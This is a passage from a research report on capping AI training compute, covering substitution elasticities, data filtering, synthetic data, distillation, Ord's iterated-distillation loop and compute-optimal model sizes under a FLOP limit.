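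The other inputs are hard to price even without a cap. Data quality, for example, has no standard unit to price. According to *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025), developers get most pre-training data from large public collections, where volume matters most, and pay premium prices for carefully selected post-training data. It is unclear whether this split reflects something basic about AI or just current technology. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what AI companies spend on data, and suggest piecing some together from suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI.

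Treating everything other than compute as a single X also hides differences among those inputs. Filtering text, hiring mathematicians to write problems and running a model for longer may each replace compute to a different degree. A full model would require estimating how the use of each input responds to the price of every other. Boskin and colleagues note that the number of such parameters in a model of consumer demand grows with roughly the square of the number of goods, which makes the approach impossible at any fine level of detail.

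Capability has no agreed unit either. Cunningham and colleagues put the elasticity of capability with respect to training compute at about 6.5, meaning that 1% more compute gives about 6.5% more capability. They measure capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, and a different scale would give a different elasticity. Similarly, the 72% in the illustration is meaningful only because doubling every input counts as doubling output.

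Well-being has no natural unit, but a cost-of-living index doesn't need one. A similar index for AI could measure how much compute it takes to reach the same capability. The elasticity of substitution doesn't depend on the scale used for capability either, only on which mixes of inputs are equally good. That is hard to decide for AI. A household can judge whether it likes a chicken dinner as much as a beef one, but nobody has the same authority to say whether a model that is better at code and worse at law is as capable as the one it replaced. Expert-written coding problems might replace a lot of compute for programming and very little for anything else, so the elasticity would be different for each skill.

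### What is known about the elasticity

No estimate of the elasticity between training compute and all other inputs appears to exist.

 

In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam and Chen (2025) added a measure of data quality to the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 formula that predicts a model's loss from its parameters and training tokens. They varied quality by adding noise to the data, and found that cleaner data could substantially reduce the model size, and hence the compute, needed for a given loss. The elasticity of substitution between data and compute is therefore probably above zero. *The Economics of AI Training Data* describes the two as strong complements at the frontier, which suggests the elasticity is low, but gives no number.

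Hao and Merrill calculate from the Chinchilla law that the elasticity of substitution between parameters and training tokens is about 0.76. The elasticity is 1/(1 + α) when the law's two exponents both equal α, and they set α to the average of the published values, 0.312. But parameters and tokens both use up the FLOP a cap allows, so this figure is little help in estimating how easily a developer could replace FLOP with something the cap doesn't count.

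Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on what AI companies bought to estimate how easily research compute, which companies use for experiments, and researchers' labour can replace each other. They had 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared research compute per employee with wages relative to the price of compute, and took the strength of the relationship as the elasticity of substitution.

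Whitfill and Wu first estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes. They then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, and the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make the inputs perfect complements.

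The results differ because the two versions imply opposite price changes. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution of compute for labor. But the largest models grew so fast that experiments nearly as large became more expensive relative to wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments, as they would if researchers couldn't do without them.

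The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. In a later paper with Cunningham and colleagues, they call the findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of each. Similar questions about training compute and data would be more useful for studying a cap.

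Even a good estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and other inputs might not hold for long. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) found that the production function for computer-vision systems clearly departs from the constant-elasticity form. The first batch of better data might replace a lot of compute and the tenth very little.

### How a cap could redirect research

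A cap could change which methods researchers look for, as well as which known methods the developer chooses. The economist John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when an input becomes more expensive relative to others, inventors have more reason to find ways of using less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. A cap could have the same effect by raising the virtual price of compute, even if the market price stays the same.

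The illustration suggests that whether the cap raises or lowers the gain from a discovery depends on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 2, a discovery that doubles what each unit of X can do raises output by 17% before the cap and by 34% after it. At 0.5, the gain falls from 11% to 2%, because compute limits what the developer can produce. The pattern is reversed for a discovery that doubles what each FLOP can do. Its gain rises from 67% to 92% at an elasticity of 0.5, and falls from 77% to 58% at 2.

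If the inputs are complements, a cap pushes research towards saving compute, which a fixed-recipe index may capture. If they are substitutes, the cap pushes research towards inputs that the index leaves out.

A cap may also slow algorithmic progress, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) argues. The effect depends largely on whether the rule limits a company's total compute or only the size of each training run. With a limit on each run, a company could still do many smaller experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, halving the size of the largest model would double the number of near-frontier experiments that the same research compute would allow. That would speed up research if a shortage of experiments had been holding it back.

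Some algorithmic improvements may help only large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic progress in pre-training has been about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If that pattern holds, a cap that keeps models small would also slow the efficiency gains that gradually weaken the cap.

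## Better data: filtering, mixing and expert-made material

In experiments published in 2025 and 2026, better selection of web text raised language models' test scores by the same amount as training with about 2 to 12 times more compute would have. The range is wide because the experiments used different baselines, tests and model sizes. None of them measured the effect of material that companies pay experts to write, and there appears to be no public estimate of how much compute that material saves.

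### From web pages to training data

Much pre-training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. DataComp-LM, a 2024 project for comparing training data sets, extracted 240 trillion tokens from the pages collected before 2023. Most of this text is of little use, so developers first filter it with simple rules. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied the standard filters to a sample of the archive. A filter for English kept 28% of the text, and a filter against repetitive pages kept 45%. RefinedWeb, a package of such rules, kept 13%.

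Developers then remove duplicates so that they don't waste compute training on the same page repeatedly. Next they filter by quality with a classifier, a small program that learns to tell good documents from ordinary ones. DataComp-LM trained its classifier on forum posts that explain things in simple terms and on instructions with good answers, then kept the pages with the highest scores. After both steps, 2.1% of the text in Mohri and colleagues' sample remained.

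Developers also choose the mixture, meaning how much of the text is code, mathematics, books, news and so on. A poor choice can produce a worse model than making no selection. Apple researchers report in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) that selecting web pages resembling material from the code-sharing site GitHub lowered a model's average score on ten tests from 56.0 to 52.3. Selecting pages resembling mathematics problems instead raised the score to 60.4.

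The order of the data can matter too, and some developers save more of the best material for the end of training. Andrej Karpathy, who wrote nanochat, a small open-source program for training language models, found that reordering files of already shuffled text changed the test scores. nanochat's *Leaderboard* describes this as unexpected. Some of the change may be chance, since seven identical runs also gave different scores.

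For post-training, companies pay doctors, mathematicians and other experts to write questions and worked answers. The companies also build reinforcement learning environments, practice tasks with automatic checks for success. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), AI researcher Beren Millidge describes environments that include near-exact copies of websites such as Airbnb and Amazon, along with browsers and file systems.

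Almost none of this work appears in a FLOP count, because writing, choosing and reordering text doesn't train the model. Filters use very little compute, and DataComp-LM found that fastText, a simple classifier, worked better than scoring pages with a language model. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute, and whether a cap counts all of it depends on the rule. But the count is the same for a well-designed environment as for a bad one.

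### Experiments that change only the data

To measure the effect of data, researchers train the same model with the same FLOP on different data sets. Nvidia did this with 8-billion-parameter models trained on 1 trillion tokens, which takes about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a 2024 collection of educational web pages, averaged 53.2 across ten tests. The model trained on DataComp-LM's data averaged 57.0, and the one trained on Nvidia's own Nemotron-CC-HQ averaged 60.1. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a study of model architecture, cites these runs as a reason to hold data fixed, because the 7-point spread is larger than the gain from the architecture it was testing.

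The Apple researchers also converted differences in scores into equivalent amounts of compute. They trained more than 500 models, 53 for each data set, using between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. To filter the data, they measured how closely 10 million web documents resembled example questions from benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. They then trained a classifier to predict this resemblance for billions of other documents and kept the top 10% of the text.

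A model trained on this selection needed about a fifth as much compute to reach the same average score as a model trained on the whole pool, a compute-equivalent gain of 4.7. The gain over DataComp-LM's filter was 1.8 on one pool of web text and 2.5 on another. Dividing 4.7 by these figures suggests that DataComp-LM's filter gave a gain of about 2.6 on the first pool and 1.9 on the second. The full gain from filtering is probably higher, because both pools had already gone through basic cleaning.

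Which data set is best seems to depend on the scale and the test. Karpathy tried several times to replace FineWeb-Edu in nanochat, including with DataComp-LM's data, and got worse results each time, although DataComp-LM's data had given the best results in Nvidia's much larger runs. In March 2026 Karpathy switched to ClimbMix, an Nvidia data set, and the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours on eight chips. Karpathy also made the model slightly smaller, which may explain part of the speedup.

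### Old recipes with new data

In 2025 Millidge suggested measuring more directly how much progress comes from data, by training old and new model designs on old and new data sets with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports an experiment of this kind. The researchers took one published training recipe and one public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the data sets from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered web crawl. They trained every combination at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, also compared recipes and data sets at up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

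At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and six years of better recipes gave 3.7.

These two gains can't simply be multiplied. Their product is 44, but the researchers estimate that changing both together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. They describe the gains as mostly independent because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores, but the gains seem to overlap a good deal when measured in compute. An index that multiplied separate factors for data and algorithms would have overstated progress here about threefold.

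The experiment was also very small. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would be 100,000 times its largest budget. Small models may benefit more from careful filtering because they have less room for useless text. The researchers add that better recipes mattered mainly because they made large training runs possible, which a test on small models can't show. The choice of benchmarks also affected the results. The Pile, a later data set with many scientific papers, legal opinions and computer programs, did worse than OpenWebText, perhaps because the tests were mostly questions in ordinary English.

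### Is algorithmic progress mostly data progress?

Epoch AI suggests that most "algorithmic progress" is really better data, drawing on an argument by Millidge. Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of mathematics, code and exam-style questions, much of it written by other models. The comparison isn't controlled, since Qwen3 also had more data, and Millidge relies partly on experience in the field. Millidge does count reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers as a major algorithmic advance, though it depends on suitable tasks.

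An online post about Millidge's argument first cited a paper by Gundlach and colleagues as support. The paper, summarised in MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes most pre-training efficiency gains to a few innovations that help more at larger scale. One of its co-authors replied that the paper doesn't show that data explains the rest, because it measures progress in loss rather than performance on tasks. The writer of the post then corrected it. Another reader pointed out that the paper accounts for all but a factor of three of an earlier estimate of progress. That estimate also uses loss, so it may leave out much of the benefit of better data, and the remaining factor of three may understate how much data contributed.

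A model trained on textbooks could get much better at answering science questions without lowering its loss on random web pages. A residual index based on loss could therefore miss much of the gain from better data, while one based on benchmarks would include it.

The line between data and algorithms is also partly arbitrary. Reinforcement learning needs both practice tasks and an algorithm, so nobody can say how much of the joint gain comes from each. A commenter made this point in response to researcher Steven Byrnes's essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). For setting a cap, whether the index includes an improvement matters more than what people call it.

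Hans Gundlach gives data quality a smaller role in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026). Gundlach examines a contest to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Everyone in the contest uses the same data, and Gundlach finds that efficiency still improved about 1.6-fold a year, or about 30-fold from 2019 to 2026. From attempts to reproduce GPT-2, Gundlach estimates that better data quality alone improved efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4. Including better use of data, such as training once on more text instead of many times on the same text, raises the factor to about 10.

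Epoch AI's Anson Ho thinks both data and scale-dependent algorithms matter, but notes that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than algorithms that need ever larger training runs.

### The falling cost of GPT-2

Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. In January 2026 nanochat matched its average score on 22 benchmarks for $73, about 600 times less. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data, without dividing the gain among them. Byrnes suggests this split:

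- cheaper hardware: 6
- better learning algorithms: 5
- optimisation, meaning faster use of the same chips: 2.5
- better data: 8

The factors multiply to 600. Byrnes guessed the split without checking it in detail. It includes a large factor for data because GPT-2 was trained on pages linked on Reddit and nanochat on FineWeb-Edu, and the models were scored on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

Only the factors of 5 and 8 matter for a compute cap, because cheaper or faster chips don't change how many FLOP a model needs. Together they imply a 40-fold fall in training compute. A fixed-recipe index would record only the factor of 5.

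The implied total is at least plausible. Karpathy believes that GPT-2, which has about 1.6 billion parameters, processed 100 billion tokens in training. That would take 9.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 22 times the 4.3 × 10¹⁹ that nanochat used. Gundlach warns that estimates of how many passes GPT-2's training made over its data could be off by a factor of three in either direction, so the true ratio could be between about 7 and 66.

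| Source | Period | Gain from data | Gain from algorithms | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 2019–2025 | 12 | 3.7 | Experiment with small models |
| Byrnes | 2019–2026 | 8 | 5 | Guess |
| Gundlach | 2019–2026 | 2–4, or about 10 with better use of data | About 30 | Contest results and attempts to reproduce GPT-2 |

Gundlach's figure for algorithms is much higher than the other two. The contest rewards any trick that lowers loss on one small model, and Gundlach suspects that some of the gains wouldn't carry over to larger models. The figures for data also come from different tests. Gundlach's data figures are based on a single benchmark, HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a passage. FineWeb-Edu may happen to suit that benchmark.

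### What companies spend on data

According to Millidge, the data suppliers Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of about $1 billion in 2025, most of it apparently from large AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including reinforcement-learning environments. Millidge thinks this spending may be growing three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as spending on compute, but says there isn't enough evidence to be sure.

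Even exact spending figures would be a poor guide to how much the data helps. A filtered collection such as FineWeb-Edu takes time and experiments to build, but other developers can download it for free. An index that weighted inputs by spending would give the collection almost no weight, however much compute it saved.

### Does better data only fit models to benchmarks?

If developers choose data because it raises benchmark scores, the scores may rise without the model becoming more capable in general. DataComp-LM compared different training examples for its classifier by testing the resulting models on benchmarks. The Apple method selects pages because they resemble benchmark questions.

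*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* provides good evidence on this, because the researchers also tested their models on benchmarks they hadn't targeted. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of targeted data scored 66.5 on the ten targeted benchmarks, compared with 64.8 for one trained on data selected by DataComp-LM's filter. On 39 other benchmarks, the targeted model scored 44.2 and the DataComp-LM model scored 46.3. Some of the targeted model's advantage therefore came from giving up performance on other skills.

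The researchers then selected data using the 39 other benchmarks and tested the model on the original ten. It scored 65.0, compared with 63.3 for a model trained on the whole pool. This 1.7-point gain is about half the 3.2 points gained by selecting data for the ten directly. On the second pool, the share was about two-thirds. Leaked answers don't seem to explain the results either, since removing pages that overlapped with the test questions made almost no difference.

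The gain also varied greatly by skill, around an average of 4.7 times. Compared with the whole pool, targeted data was worth 10.4 times more compute on simple science questions but only 1.8 times more on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that classifier-based filtering improved models' performance on tasks but didn't always make them better at predicting the high-quality text the classifier had learned from. Training on filtered web pages could even work better than training on that high-quality text directly. The paper's explanation is that the classifier in effect filters the high-quality text too.

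Ho guesses that fitting to benchmarks makes progress look only slightly faster than it is, because models do generalise to some extent. The Apple results suggest a larger correction for data chosen to match a test. But narrow gains can still matter. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would care about data that made a model better at hacking, even if it made the model worse at everything else.

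### Do the gains run out?

Filtering has a limit because each filter also discards some useful text. Mohri and colleagues trained models on small samples of Common Crawl, with and without filters. Given enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did better when trained on the unfiltered text than on the output of any of five filters. Larger models seem able to learn from the good text despite the bad text around it. Adding pages whose words had been shuffled even helped some of them.

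The compute needed for raw text to overtake RefinedWeb rises quickly with the size of the archive. For all 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that this would take about 10³⁰ FLOP, a million times MIRI's proposed cap. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest sample had 10 billion tokens. They expect filtering to remain important when compute is scarce.

The Apple researchers found the same pattern much earlier on the second of their two pools, which was already fairly clean. They fitted a formula for the best percentage of text to keep:

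F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

Here C is training compute in FLOP. The formula gives 4% at 10²⁰ FLOP and 22% at 10²³. Extrapolated beyond the experiments, it gives 40% at 10²⁴ and reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵, where this kind of filtering would stop helping. Frontier models use more compute than that, but a developer under MIRI's cap would not. Measuring the gain from filtering on the largest models could therefore underestimate the gain for the smaller models that a cap allows.

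Strict filtering can also leave too little text. The top 10% of the Apple researchers' second pool contains 630 billion tokens, while a model with DeepSeek-V3's active parameter count could train on about 4.5 trillion under the cap. Keeping 40% would give about 2.5 trillion, so the developer would still have to repeat text, find more or write more.

Experts can keep producing new data, but this takes time and money. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines the worry that AI companies would need millions of recorded examples of people doing every kind of job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that this and other limits would slow AI progress but not stop it. Companies can also have models write some of the data, which costs less than paying experts but uses compute that a cap on the new model's training may not count.

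## Synthetic data and distillation

Synthetic data is text that one model writes to help train another. Writing it takes compute, sometimes more than training the second model. A cap on the second model's training may not count this compute, because it goes into running the first model. Reported savings in the second model's training compute range from less than twofold to more than thirtyfold. Including the first model's compute shrinks these savings and in some cases eliminates them.

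### How one model helps train another

The simplest method is rephrasing. A developer has a model rewrite a web page, for example as an encyclopedia article or as questions and answers. The facts come from the page, so the model only has to present them well.

A model can also write new problems and solutions. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answers, so the developer can generate many attempts and keep the correct ones, though the rejected attempts also use compute.

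For harder skills, developers can record the reasoning a strong model (the teacher) writes out while solving a problem, and train another model (the student) to predict that text.

In the original form of distillation, the teacher processes the same text as the student, rather than writing new text, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. After "the cat sat on the", it might give 50% to "mat" and 20% to "sofa". In ordinary training the student learns only from the token that came next in the text, whereas in distillation it learns to match all the teacher's probabilities. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers don't agree on why this helps.

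### A teacher and a student under a cap

Suppose a teacher with 100 billion active parameters writes 1 trillion tokens. Writing takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a third of what training takes. The teacher therefore uses 2 × 10²³ FLOP. A student with 10 billion parameters then trains on the tokens, which takes 6 × 10²² FLOP. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.)

Under a cap of 10²³ FLOP, the student's training run fits if generating the synthetic data doesn't count. If generation does count, the total is 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which exceeds the cap. If the developer keeps only one sample in ten, the teacher has to generate 10 trillion tokens, which alone takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twenty times the cap. Training the teacher beforehand on 10 trillion tokens would have taken another 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

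| What the rule counts | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| The student's training | 6 × 10²² |
| The above, plus writing the tokens the student uses | 2.6 × 10²³ |
| The above, plus writing the rejected tokens | 2.06 × 10²⁴ |
| The above, plus the teacher's training | 8.06 × 10²⁴ |

The last total is about 134 times the first, for the same student. It is also the hardest to justify, because the teacher may have other uses. If a hundred students split the teacher's training compute equally, each share would be 6 × 10²² FLOP, as much as the student's own training used.

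MIRI's draft treaty leaves inference outside the cap, so it appears to count only the compute used to train the student. The European Union's rules also count the compute used to generate at least some synthetic data. The example also leaves out the compute the teacher uses to process its instructions and source pages. In rephrasing, processing a page can take about as much compute as rewriting it.

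### What distillation saves

DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT, is an early example from 2019. It kept 97% of BERT's capability with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Counting only DistilBERT's own FLOP makes efficiency appear to improve more than thirtyfold. But DistilBERT couldn't have existed without BERT, and the two models together took about 3% more compute than BERT alone.

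Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, studied this trade-off with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 billion tokens. In simplified form, they count compute like this:

C = 6 × Nₛ × Dₛ + 2 × Nₜ × Dₛ + 6 × Nₜ × Dₜ

As before, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The labels s and t refer to the student and the teacher. The terms are the compute for training the student, generating the teacher's predictions and training the teacher.

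"Distillation Scaling Laws" fits a formula for the student's loss and uses it to compare distillation with ordinary training. If the teacher's compute is left out, distillation does better at modest budgets, but ordinary training catches up at a level of compute that rises with the student's size. If the teacher's training is included, the best student is always worse than a model trained in the ordinary way with the same total compute. Distillation therefore saves compute only if the teacher already exists or has other uses.

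A developer who can freely buy compute has no reason to train a teacher for a single student. A binding cap could change this, because it makes a FLOP inside the student's run more valuable than a FLOP outside it. In the terms used earlier, the virtual price of compute rises above the market price. Methods that use more compute in total could then become worthwhile, and an index based on models from before the cap would barely reflect them.

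In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), Lu and Liu trained 24 teachers of different sizes, on different amounts of text, and used each to help train a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens. Without a teacher, the student averaged 40.1% on 15 benchmarks. The best teachers improved its scores by an average of 4.3% in relative terms, which would raise that average to roughly 41.8%. A model of the same size reached 41.9% through ordinary training on 80 billion tokens, so the best teachers helped about as much as using 1.6 times as much compute to train the student, though the scores are noisy.

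One of the two best teachers was the same size as the student but had trained on 300 billion tokens. With that teacher's training and predictions included, the student took more than seven times the compute of ordinary training, for a gain equivalent to 1.6 times the compute. The teacher scored 43.2%, better than the student.

Training the teacher with more compute doesn't always help the student. A teacher with 8 billion parameters improved the student's scores by 4.3% when the teacher had been trained on 30 billion tokens, but by only 2.8% when it had been trained on 300 billion. Busbridge and colleagues found the same pattern, known as the capacity gap. As a teacher improves, its predictions become harder for a small student to match. An index therefore can't predict capability simply by adding the teacher's FLOP to the student's.

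### What rewritten text saves

Microsoft's Phi models were an early test of synthetic text in pre-training. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, credit the series with pioneering "textbook-style" data, in which a model writes new educational text instead of rewriting an existing page. Phi-4's developers argued that such data especially improves reasoning, but acknowledged that it can leave a model with a weaker grasp of facts and more prone to making things up.

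Kang and colleagues, mostly at Meta, trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on web pages, synthetic text and mixtures of the two. They generated most of the synthetic text with Mistral-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model. At larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds original pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on original pages alone. The original pages were unfiltered, so ordinary filtering might have produced part of this gain.

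Generating the synthetic text also takes compute, which reduces the gain. Training a student with 1 billion parameters takes 6 billion FLOP per token, and generating a token with Mistral-7B takes about 14 billion. If a third of the training tokens are rewritten, generation adds an average of 4.7 billion FLOP per training token. A 5- to 10-fold gain then falls to about 2.8- to 5.6-fold, or less if the compute for reading the original pages is included. The gain would shrink less if the student were larger or if several students were trained on the same text.

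Rewriting pages also seems to give some benefit beyond filtering. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of rewriting pages by training student models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, usually half rewritten and half original. Students trained on DataComp-LM's filtered web pages averaged 13.8 on 12 benchmarks. The average was 14.8 with pages rewritten as tables and 15.3 with pages rewritten as mathematics problems. Of eight older rewriting prompts, only one gave clearly better results than the filtered pages.

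The rewriting model didn't need to be large. Mathematics problems from a 1-billion-parameter model gave an average of 15.3, while those from a 27-billion-parameter model in the same family gave 14.8. Kang and colleagues similarly found that a model with 8 billion parameters produced more useful text than one with 3 billion, but that using one with 70 billion brought no further improvement.

Generation can therefore take very little compute. Niklaus and colleagues used a model with 1.7 billion parameters to write FinePhrase, a public data set of 486 billion tokens. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, this took about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 0.2% of MIRI's proposed cap. Students trained on its tables, mixed with web pages, averaged 17.2. Counting generation toward a cap would barely restrict the use of this kind of data. Much of the benefit seems to come from knowing how to rewrite a page,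 and FLOP counts don't measure that knowledge.

Rewriting can also ease the shortage of text that strict filtering creates. Niklaus and colleagues had a model rewrite low-quality pages as tutorials, then replaced half of a high-quality data set with those tutorials. The student models' average score rose from 11.8 to 13.0.

### Where synthetic text fails

Synthetic text works poorly on its own. Kang and colleagues found that models trained only on rewritten pages learned no faster than models trained on ordinary web pages, and that models trained only on synthetic textbooks did noticeably worse. Even a mixture with two-thirds textbooks was worse than no textbooks. Niklaus and colleagues found that students trained only on rewritten tutorials averaged 12.3, compared with 14.3 when half the text was original.

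Kang and colleagues put the best share of rewritten text at about 30%, while Niklaus and colleagues got their highest scores with 60% to 80%. Kang and colleagues measured loss on ordinary text, whereas Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks, which may favour student models trained on many questions and answers. Rewriting pages as tables raised scores on SQuAD v2, a reading test, by 18.7 points, but lowered them on HellaSwag, the test of sensible endings. An index based on loss could therefore give the same data a very different value from one based on benchmarks.

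Repetition is another problem. Niklaus and colleagues examined 10,000 mathematics texts written by a small Qwen 3 model and found that 7,619 began the same way. SmolLM2, the model behind FinePhrase, followed instructions less reliably, and only 68% of its outputs in a smaller sample contained a complete solution. But its texts were more varied, and student models trained on them performed better. Niklaus and colleagues credit the variety, although SmolLM2 had also been trained in rewriting.

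Some researchers worry about model collapse, in which models that learn from other models' output gradually lose the variety of human writing. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of collapse with rewritten pages, but their results with textbooks fitted the predicted pattern. They tested only one round of training, though, and the worry is mainly about many rounds.

### Models trained before the cap

If a cap takes effect when capable models are already in use, developers can use those models as teachers instead of training new ones, and so benefit from compute used before the cap. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would stop training runs above its cap but let people keep using existing AI. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, four to five times the proposed cap. Both models are publicly available, so a student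 trained within the cap could learn from their output.

It isn't obvious how an index should treat such a student. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) left distilled models out of its estimate of algorithmic progress, because distillation and large amounts of synthetic data bring in compute from outside the final training run. This makes sense for measuring algorithms, but under a cap it would leave out a method developers had more reason to use. A residual index that includes distilled models counts the teacher's compute as an improvement in efficiency, and projecting the index forward assumes that better teachers will keep appearing.

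Epoch AI points out that distillation lets a model reach existing capabilities with less compute but doesn't let it exceed them. If a cap stops anyone from training a larger teacher model, learning from pre-cap models might give a one-time jump towards their level instead of a gain every year. The jump could still be large, since many existing models took more than ten times the compute that MIRI's cap would allow.

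Students sometimes surpass their teachers. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, tested a method in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores each token. They used mathematics problems, models of 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, and teachers already trained with reinforcement learning. Whenever the student was larger than its teacher, it ended up outscoring it. But a student under a cap would often be smaller than a pre-cap teacher, and the smallest students gained less from the largest teachers than from smaller ones. The 0.5-billion-parameter student reached 40.8% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher but only 37.7% with a 14-billion-parameter one.

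### Ord's loop

Models could keep improving under a cap if they could produce training data better than their own unaided answers. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) describes how this might work. A model usually answers better when it reasons at length than when it responds immediately. A developer could train a successor to give the better answers without the long reasoning, then let the successor reason at length to produce even better answers, and repeat the process. Ord calls this iterated distillation and amplification.

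Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. It started as a random network that suggested moves and estimated who would win. In each round, the network played 25,000 games against itself, searching through thousands of possible continuations to find better moves than it could suggest without the search. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of the search.

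After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days. By then, its network played at about the level of a human professional even without search.

A similar loop for language models would be a serious problem for a cap on training compute. Most of the computation could happen during inference, and if each successor were a new model, every training run could stay below the limit. The index would also need to track how many rounds developers had completed, because FLOP and spending on data would not reveal that number.

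Ord says it is not at all clear that the loop would work for language models. It might stop improving after a few rounds, need ever larger models, or take years of engineering. The rules of Go also determine who won, a check that most tasks lack. Mathematics and programming offer similar checks, so Ord thinks the loop might work there and not elsewhere. For essays, Ord suggests that a model could write many drafts, edit them and keep the best, but it would have to judge quality without a reliable test.

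Public evidence is limited. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, finds that the preconditions are in place, mainly because falling inference costs make long reasoning cheaper to generate. However, the paper also finds that the data can't show whether any company is running the loop. Companies would want cheap inference anyway, because they sell it to customers.

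Bao and colleagues tested something close to a chain of successors. They distilled a small expert into a larger model, used that model to teach a still larger one, and continued up the family. Every chain produced a lower peak score than distilling the small expert directly into the final model, even though the intermediate teachers scored higher than the expert. This counts against the idea that passing skills along a chain is enough to improve them. But the intermediate teachers did not use extra search or longer reasoning to improve their answers before the next round, and that step produces the gain in Ord's loop.

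## Training longer, smaller or sparser for the same FLOP

A developer at the cap can also change how a training run uses its FLOP. "Training longer" can mean training a smaller model on more text or updating the model in smaller batches. A smaller model trained on more text takes less compute to use but is slightly worse than the best model the same FLOP could have produced. Using smaller batches takes more months but can save up to half the FLOP. Sparse models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, have the largest measured gains, from about twofold to sevenfold, but need more memory.

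### The best size for a given number of FLOP

The Chinchilla law, which predicts loss from parameters (N) and training tokens (D), is based on more than 400 language models that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained. It takes its name from a model they built in the same project. Their fitting program stopped too early, and the published constants implied that about 70 tokens per parameter was best, although Chinchilla itself used 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the colours of dots in a published graph and fitted the formula again:

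L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

L is the loss. The first term is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, the second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the text grows.

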